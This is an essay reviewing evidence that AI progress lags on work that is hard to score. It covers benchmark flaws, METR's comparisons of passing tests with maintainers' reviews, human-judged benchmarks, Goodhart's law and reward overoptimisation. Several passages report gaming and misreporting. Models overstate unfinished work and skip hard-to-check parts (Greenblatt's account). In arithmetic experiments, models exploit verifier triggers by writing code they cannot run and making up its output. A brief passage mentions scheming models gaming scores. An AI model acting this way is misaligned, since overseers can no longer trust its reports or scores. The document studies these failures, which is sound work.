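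The test changed during this period. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because they were increasingly running out of tokens. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and 7 removals among the original 50 Tier 4 problems. Of the 43 that remain, two are public. Astra's score matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems.

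If all 19 errors had made correct answers count as wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 62% on the original set. That is a serious flaw, but it explains little of the rise from 5%. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. This is roughly what Hardt's account would predict.

OpenAI's role is another reason for caution. The company funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI could not see and 25% of the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Since Astra failed at most one problem or so, access to some of the answers can't account for most of its score.

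ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals players have to discover for themselves. The best model scored 0.50% when ARC Prize released it in March 2026. Astra's results in September depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. The Standard harness lets the model keep only notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

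| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, Astra beat its best Standard result by 34 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Standard scores are the right ones for comparing the models under the same conditions, while the 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do with the memory tools its developer built for it.

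Epoch repaired FrontierMath, but OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real programming problems. In February 2026 the company published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A model that passes a flawed test may simply remember the particular solution that the test accepts, so a higher score near the top of the ranking could reflect better recall rather than better programming.

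### Where exact scoring was not enough

Some tasks have stayed hard despite clear scores. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions with fixed answers, and the best score reported on its text-only questions by September 2026 was 61.4%. The fixed answers make the exam easy to mark, but a model still needs expert knowledge to pass. The exam may also contain errors, as FrontierMath did, so 100% may not be attainable.

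*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 problems chosen from 652 open ones on a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, the best of the five systems tested, Astra, solved two.

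Lean is about as reliable as a verifier can be. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes, but Lean rejects any proof with a missing step. It also gives a failed proof no credit, however close it came. This lack of feedback stops a training loop when a model never succeeds, and it makes it hard for researchers to compare methods. A system with Astra's observed success rate would solve none of the 68 problems about 13% of the time, so two solutions against zero is weak evidence that one method is better than another. Researchers could give partial credit for promising ideas, but someone would then have to judge which ideas are promising.

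### Stanley and Lehman's objection

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that scoring progress towards an ambitious goal can make the goal harder to reach. They say the discoveries that lead to a distant goal often don't resemble it, so a process that keeps only what looks closer to the goal will discard them.

In one set of maze experiments, a program bred simulated robots to find the exit. When it favoured robots that finished closer to the exit, the search got stuck in dead ends that ran towards the exit and stopped at a wall. When it ignored the exit and favoured robots that reached places no earlier robot had reached, it found the exit far more often. The way out led away from the exit at first, so distance to the exit was a bad guide even though it was perfectly measurable.

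Searching for novelty also has drawbacks, because in a large enough space most new things are useless. And optimising a single fixed score can sometimes lead to new discoveries. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with only wins and losses as feedback. David Silver, one of its developers, recounts in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, including Lehman, 2026) that it rediscovered opening patterns people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Go suits a fixed score unusually well, because every game against an equal opponent produces a winner and so gives the program something to learn from.

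Stanley and Lehman's argument is therefore strongest where the goal is remote and the score measures apparent closeness to it. It gives a reason to have many different benchmarks and to fund some work that does badly on all of them. For example, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, came out of machine translation and later took over much of image recognition. Teams that only copied the leaders on ImageNet would not have found it. But translation had benchmarks too, so this is an argument against relying on one score more than against scoring.

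### Why these curves cannot prove the claim

Machine learning has succeeded mostly in fields that used the common task method. The scores may not have caused that success, because people choose what to score and may have chosen problems that were already easier to solve.

Benchmark designers usually want tasks that current models fail and future models might manage. If every model scores zero for ten years, nobody learns which method is better. Once models approach a perfect score, people move on, as they did with the handwritten digits of MNIST when methods reached about 99.87%. ARC Prize designs its series to change along with frontier AI, and is working out what should follow ARC-AGI-3. So scores on the best-known benchmarks tend to start low and climb steeply, and then the benchmarks drop out of use. A collection of such curves would look impressive even if progress across all checkable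 tasks were quite uneven. Adamczewski and Bloom selected problems partly for their difficulty, and got very different results from the same model that nearly completed Tier 4.

The choice of tasks can also affect which methods survive. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that biased task selection and the habits of a research community can unfairly favour some kinds of model over others. A method that would have done well on tasks nobody chose may never attract enough users to improve.

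Announcements of individual successes have a more obvious selection problem. OpenAI published ten mathematical results from Astra in the summer of 2026, and one of its researchers acknowledged that it had also tried other major problems without success. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company didn't disclose how many. Ten successes in twelve attempts would be much stronger evidence of ability than ten in a thousand. A fixed set of problems such as FrontierMath Erdős is more informative because the results include every failure.

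Even complete benchmark records wouldn't let us compare progress on measurable tasks with progress on fuzzy ones, because they cover only tasks that someone has scored. Models may have become much better at deciding which research question is worth a year's work, or they may have hardly improved, and their benchmark results are consistent with both. To find out, someone would have to give old and new models the same hard-to-score tasks and pay for careful human review.

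The effects of measurement are harder to separate from those of money. Speech recognition gained both reliable scores and renewed funding in 1986, so we can't tell from its later progress how much the scores would have achieved alone. If good scores attract money and money produces progress, then work on measurable targets does advance faster, but partly because funders favour it. Alignment research could make up some of that difference if funders supported it before it had a convincing score.

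## Whether progress is slower on work that is hard to score

A direct test of the claim would use two sets of equally difficult tasks, one easier to score than the other. Researchers would give both sets to several generations of models and pay experts to judge all the results carefully. Each existing study does only part of this.

Such a test could show whether models do worse on hard-to-score tasks and whether they improve more slowly on them. These are separate questions, because models could be worse at fuzzy tasks than at crisp ones every year and still improve equally fast at both. The argument that alignment keeps falling behind depends on a difference in the rate of improvement, so showing that today's models are bad at fuzzy work isn't enough to support it.

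Which kind of task improves faster can also depend on the scale used. Suppose success rises from 50% to 80% on easy-to-score tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard-to-score ones. The easy-to-score tasks improved more in percentage points (30 against 20), but the hard-to-score tasks improved more relative to where they started, since their success rate tripled. The odds of success (successes per failure) rose about fourfold on both. A claim that fuzzy work improves more slowly is more convincing if it holds on more than one of these scales.

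### Messy tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, examined both how well agents performed and how quickly they improved. The paper is best known for the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In an appendix, the researchers examined whether agents improved more slowly on messy tasks. To score messiness, they listed 16 properties that make real work harder than a typical benchmark, such as a novel situation, a limited resource that the agent can use up, or a need to coordinate in real time. They gave each task one point for each property it had.

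Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks that took people less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier group. The researchers found no sign of a plateau or of much slower progress on the messier tasks.

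This comparison is some of the best evidence against a difference in the rate of progress, partly because it takes the length of the tasks into account. However, none of the tasks was very messy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and the highest was 8, while the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

The larger weakness is that a messy task can still be easy to score. The paper lists automatic scoring as one of the ways its tasks differ from realistic work. In two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, the agent had to guess a hidden function and be sparing with its probes for information. It got little feedback while it worked, but its answer could be checked against the actual function. The analysis is therefore more informative about how agents cope with difficult conditions than about goals that people struggle to score.

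### The same code under tests and under review

Two later METR studies compared how a test suite and a person scored the same code, which avoids the problem of matching tasks for difficulty.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged none ready to use. They estimated that the four that passed the tests each needed about 26 more minutes of human work, on tasks that had taken the original maintainers 1.3 hours on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The study was small, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects.

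METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) fixed both problems. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told who had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 100% means the model's changes were accepted as often as the human-written ones.

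After this adjustment, acceptance by maintainers was on average 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the tests. With a standard error of 2.7 points, that is strong evidence of a difference in level. The evidence on rate is much weaker. The tests showed faster improvement than the maintainers did in most of METR's comparisons, but the size of the difference varied a lot:

| Comparison | How much faster the test score rose (points per year) | Standard error |
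|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that were the best at release, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Only the project Sphinx, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| Only the project scikit-learn, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |

Which measure rose faster also depends on the scale. METR's figures imply that the test score rose by about 28 points a year from an average of 56%, while the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose by about 18 points a year from an average of 32%. The acceptance rate rose more slowly in points but slightly faster relative to its average.

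From maintainers' reasons for rejecting code, METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, such as following a project's standards, which the tests don't score. GPT-5 passed the tests almost as often as Sonnet 4.5 (on 61 of 95 tasks compared with 63), but its code quality was much worse. So models can improve at something the benchmark doesn't measure, and how much they improve seems to depend on the developer. The study doesn't show whether Anthropic trained for code quality with some other score or whether code quality improved as a side effect of other training.

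The real gap could be smaller than measured. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. METR also assumed that code that failed the tests was bad. It found only one exception among 27 tasks it checked, but OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found many tests that rejected correct code, at least among the problems that models often failed.

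A similar gap between code and finished software appears outside benchmarks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A simple bottleneck would produce the same gap between coding and releases. If a team spent 36% of its time coding and did that part 2.8 times as fast, it would finish about 30% more releases even if everything else took as long as before. Some of that other work may be hard to score, such as deciding what to build, but some may just be waiting for other people, so we can't conclude from this gap that AI does little for work that tests can't check.

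### Whole pieces of work

Two benchmarks move further from automatic scoring by asking people to judge entire deliverables. One is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's.

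BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o's work was as good as or better than the professional's in 13.7% of comparisons. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports 47% for Claude Opus 4.1, which came out about 15 months later. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74%. The occupations include editors and journalists, so these gains cover some professional writing.

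*Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports newer scores on a variant called GDPval-AA v2, where Claude Opus 5 reached an Elo rating of 1861, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. The rating is relative to other models, so we can't convert it into a win rate against professionals.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is much harder for models. It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and a tree-care company wants a 60-second animated advertisement. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

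When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, an increase from 6 projects to about 38. Import AI (2026), which dates the update to July 2026, gives 16.1%. Better software around the models may explain part of the rise, since the newer models ran with improved tools and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project.

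People judge the work in both benchmarks, so human judging alone can't explain why the best scores are about 74% on GDPval and 16% on the RLI. Windfall Trust points out that GDPval gives models detailed instructions, whereas the RLI uses the underspecified descriptions that freelancers get. Many RLI projects also require skill with 3D or video software. These differences seem to affect the level of scores far more than switching from tests to maintainers' judgements did in METR's study.

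Both scores rose quickly. GDPval gained about 33 points in 15 months, and the RLI gained 13 in about eight months. The odds of success rose more on the RLI, about sevenfold compared with less than sixfold on GDPval, even though the period was shorter. Neither benchmark has a matched set of automatically scored tasks, so we can't tell whether progress would have been faster on those. But the gains do show that models can improve quickly at work without an answer key.

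Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that even these tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they really want and decide which projects are worth taking.

The RLI also shows how easily a poor grader could distort the measured rate of progress. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. The judge then scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators scored it at 8.3%. The judge therefore overstated the improvement over the earlier models by a factor of about three.

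One cause was that the automated judge couldn't operate professional software well enough to inspect the files. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model with an attractive picture made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D model to see that it is crude. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for choosing between them. But an error that grows with newer models makes progress on fuzzy work look faster than it is, and could hide a real difference in rate between fuzzy and measurable work.

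### Research without a set answer

Research is harder to score than most freelance work, because researchers have to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked researchers who had written the paper to grade the result like a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

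They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper's question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other's was how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model was prepared for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

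The agent did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand expected it to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the failures were errors of judgement. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it tried a few possible signals, found that none worked, and treated this as evidence that none could. It finished both projects with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the human graders' later objections, but the agent mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats.

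The contrast between the engineering and the research judgement fits the claim that models do worse at work that is hard to score. However, many human-written papers also fail to meet the standard of a top conference. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two questions are also a very small sample, although a run on one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. The study provides no evidence about the rate of progress, because no older model attempted the same questions.

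Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could make research judgement trainable. The agent's own reviewer never accepted any of its drafts. Both papers were bad, so the share of bad work it passes ($f$ in the earlier notation for noisy verifiers) looks low, which is encouraging, but the share of good work it passes ($t$) is unknown. A reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record and would be useless for training.

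Greenblatt's April 2026 account for Redwood Research also suggests that models perform poorly on work that is hard to check. He reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold unfinished work and barely seemed to try on the tasks that were hardest to check, such as conceptual work and writing. They were most likely to skip parts that were difficult and where it was hard to tell whether they had finished. He suspects that training rewarded them for leaving out parts where a failure would have been obvious, and for not mentioning the omission.

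His evidence on the rate of progress is mixed. He found the overselling less severe in Opus 4.6 than in Opus 4.5. But if he is right that the work's appearance improves faster than its quality, a reviewer who checks quickly will overestimate progress on the tasks that are hardest to check.

Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant attempt by the agent to hide or misrepresent results, and it often dropped an appealing claim when its experiments didn't support it. They used a newer model and told it that it was being evaluated, and either could explain the difference.

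### Fuzzy tasks that people judge well

AI is now better than expert humans at persuasion, at least in text, even though persuasion has no answer key and no rule for what makes a good argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI.

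The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI beat them by another 4.6 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

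The study mostly measures how persuasive AI systems are, rather than how fast they have improved. It mentions that early systems were no more persuasive than ordinary people on average and couldn't match professional debaters, so models have clearly improved a great deal. But no common test covers both the old and new systems, so we can't calculate the rate of improvement.

Whether this counts against the claim depends on what "hard to score" means. Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for their views before and after they are given an argument. This is easy and measures something close to the target, even if experts might disagree about which of two arguments is more persuasive. Persuasion is therefore a fuzzy task that can be scored fairly well. The experts who judge GDPval's tasks are probably also good at recognising competent work in their own profession. Rapid gains on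 such tasks show that a lack of formal criteria doesn't stop progress.

The same experiments included a task that people judged badly. In his early version of the argument, Christiano contrasted persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came largely from how much information it produced, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

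Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and they could hardly tell which partners had made things up. So their answers measure persuasion well but are a poor measure of whether they ended up better informed. Because people share this error, asking more people wouldn't help. A company that trained a model on how much users felt they had learned could end up rewarding false claims.

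If the goal is a lasting change of mind, the immediate rating is a limited measure even of persuasion. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### What the level and rate evidence adds up to

The evidence that models perform worse on hard-to-score work is fairly strong. It is clearest in METR's comparison of test results with maintainers' judgements, because both apply to the same code. In other comparisons, the hard-to-score work also tends to be less familiar to models, longer or more dependent on awkward software, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from its being hard to score.

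The case that progress on fuzzy work is slower is weaker. The messiness analysis found no difference in the rate of improvement, the maintainers' reviews provide only weak evidence of one, and scores on GDPval and the RLI rose quickly. Fuzzy work might improve at the same rate, but with a delay. If we draw straight lines through METR's figures, maintainers accepted code from September 2025 models about as often as the tests passed code from models a year earlier. A constant one-year delay would be a much smaller problem than a growing gap, but METR's data are too noisy to show which is happening.

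Almost all the evidence on the rate of progress also comes from work that people can judge well once they take the time. The tasks that matter most for alignment are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For these, we have a few measurements of how well models perform at a given time, but no reliable series over time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on a larger set of papers. To measure a rate, they would also have to test older models on the same questions, because otherwise a better result might only mean that the new questions were easier.

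## What happens to the real goal when its measure is optimised

A model can raise its score without reaching the target the score is meant to measure. Random verifier errors mostly just slow training, but when a verifier keeps making the same error and the model can learn to trigger it, the score stops being a reliable measure of progress toward the target.

### Errors that a model can learn

Suppose a grader passes 70% of correct answers, 90% of wrong answers that contain an invented citation, and 20% of other wrong answers. Training makes an answer more likely if it passes more often than the model's other answers, so in the long run training favours wrong answers with invented citations over correct answers.

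More checking only speeds this up, because it gives the model a clearer signal to move in the wrong direction. If the grader checks ten answers of each kind, the invented citations get more passes than the correct answers about four times in five. With a hundred of each, they get more passes almost every time.

The damage may not show at first. Suppose 30% of the model's answers are correct at the start and 1% contain an invented citation. In an idealised version of training, each kind's share grows in proportion to how far its pass rate exceeds the average:

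| Amount of training (arbitrary units) | Correct | Invented citation | Other wrong answers | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 69% | 36% |
| 7.4 | 83% | 12% | 5% | 70% |
| 17 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| 30 | 7% | 93% | 0% | 89% |

Someone watching only the pass rate would see steady progress. Measuring the grader's error rate before training wouldn't give much warning either. At the start, the grader passes only 21% of all wrong answers, so $t-f$ is 0.49, much better than the noisy judge's 0.2 in the earlier example. Gupta and Joshi call a mistake of this kind exploitable if the model produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

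Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by building specific mistakes into an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate verifier, the success rate rose from about 20% to 90%.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers only delayed learning, even when the verifier rejected everything written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify them. Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. A verifier that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, which left the models little to learn from, and their accuracy stalled.

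The researchers also tried a verifier that passed any answer containing a particular word. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off below its normal peak. With "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $w$:

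$$C(w) = \frac{1}{|S_w|}\sum_{y_i \in S_w} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_w$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage a perfect verifier would give answer $y_i$. Rewarding a common trigger leads to collapse if answers containing it tend to be worse than average, but accuracy only levels off if they tend to be better. Rare triggers that tend to appear in bad answers mostly disappear before they matter.

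So the amount of error in the measure matters less than what the model has to do to exploit it. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though it let through fewer wrong answers at the start.

Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect verifier on one step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse. The models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. These results are encouraging for targets with an accurate check that takes a lot of resources to run, though the evidence comes from hand-made errors on one arithmetic task.

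### Four ways a measure can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version of Goodhart's law in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people often conflate under that name.

In the *regressional* variant, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for luck or other noise in the measure. For example, height goes with skill at basketball, but the tallest people are unlikely to be the best players. If the measure is $M = G + Z$, where the goal $G$ and the noise $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, then

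$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,m$$

When the goal and the noise vary equally, on average only half of a high score reflects the goal. The expected goal still rises with the score, so with this kind of noise, optimisation improves the goal by less than the score rises but doesn't harm it.

In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge's readings may predict storm damage well until the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit and the readings become too low.

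The *causal* variant arises when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so starts grading students on how many they ask. The students ask more questions, some of which get in the way of learning.

The *adversarial* variant involves another agent with different goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. This variant is the most relevant to scheming, because a scheming model would have its own reasons to score well.

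### How far a model can safely pursue a score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the target rises and then falls as a model optimises a proxy. Their proxies were reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised a language model against one of these, and scored the result with the large one.

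They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which captures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the starting model's. They tried two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning (RL). The target followed these curves:

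$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the target improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000 answers.

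Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so the target is $d(1-0.1d)$. It peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$ and returns to zero at $d=10$. Beyond that, the model is worse than when it started, though the proxy score may still be rising. Stopping halfway to the peak, at $d=2.5$, achieves 75% of the maximum gain, so stopping early loses fairly little. On the RL curve, the target returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, rather than twice, whatever the constants. That doesn't make RL safer, because the two methods increase divergence at very different rates.

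The experiment treated the large reward model's scores as the truth, so the curves don't include errors that arise when human raters themselves prefer the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern even in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model to exploit. The RL curve fitted the share of comparisons the model won, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for a bias towards long answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

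Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality between answers, $K$ is the permitted divergence ($d^2$ in the notation above), $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is the smaller term, the possible gain grows in proportion to $d$, like the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm.

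More data helps very slowly, since doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful $K$ by about 0.7. If every comparison is relevant, doubling the limit that 1,000 comparisons allow would take trillions of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the scaling with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, their theory assumes that labels are either correct or randomly noisy, so it leaves out errors that all raters share.

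### Rewarding one task out of two

A proxy can also do harm when it measures one thing perfectly and leaves out another. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for employment in their 1991 multitask model. When an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the others. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their work in comparing designing AI rewards to designing incentives for people whose actions an employer can't fully observe.

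A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a worker divides one unit of effort between a measured task $m$ and an unmeasured task $u$, and the employer gets

$$V = \sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u}, \qquad m + u = 1$$

If the employer rewards only $m$, the worker puts all their effort into it and $V$ is 1. An equal split gives $\sqrt{0.5} + \sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$. The square roots give each task diminishing returns, so the first bit of effort on a neglected task raises $V$ a lot. Reserving just 10% of the effort for $u$ raises $V$ to 1.26, which recovers almost two-thirds of the loss.

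The reward can still be worthwhile if it makes the worker work harder. Suppose that without it the worker would split a smaller total effort $e$ equally between the tasks. Then $V = \sqrt{2e}$, which is less than 1 when $e < 1/2$. So rewarding only the measured task is better than no reward if it more than doubles total effort.

The model of an agent dividing fixed hours between tasks applies only partly to training, because one update to a neural network can improve several skills at once. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the word "Certainly" left arithmetic mostly intact, while rewarding "python" destroyed it. The effect depended on whether the rewarded behaviour interfered with the unmeasured one. Optimising for tests also doesn't seem to determine code quality, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar test results in METR's study but differed a lot in quality.

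Competition for effort is more plausible when a model works within a limit on time or tokens. An agent can then use its last thousand tokens either to polish the visible result or to check a step that nobody will inspect. Greenblatt's complaint that models skipped work that was hard to check fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that training on measured tasks was the cause.

The assumption of a fixed budget is much closer to the truth for a laboratory's staff and compute, since chips running one experiment can't run another. If managers promote people for benchmark gains, researchers have a reason to neglect alignment work even if they think it matters. But a laboratory can also reserve staff and compute for that work. In the example, a 10% reserve helps a lot because the first bit of effort is so valuable. If alignment research needed a large minimum effort to produce anything useful,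 the same reserve might achieve nothing. We can't determine from the model which is true, or how strongly real laboratories reward benchmark gains.

Manheim suggests some ways to weaken bad incentives, such as keeping the metric secret, choosing it at random, using several metrics, or picking one only after the work is done. A laboratory could, for instance, decide which property to audit only once a model is finished. But secrecy can make people distrust the system, and late feedback gives them less chance to improve.

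### When optimising a proxy does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more general version of this problem. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out has its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise the optimiser could take a little more from one of those attributes, use it to increase one the proxy includes, and get a higher score. In the two-task example, this state is the point where $u=0$.

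In the paper's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Optimising a measure that included any two of these eventually left people worse off than at the start.

Gains in other attributes could make up for a neglected one falling to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore give a condition, compactness, under which the loss of value can become arbitrarily large. Compactness requires that, for any level of value, the states that reach at least that level within the resource limit form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, no amount of one attribute can compensate for an endless decline in another.

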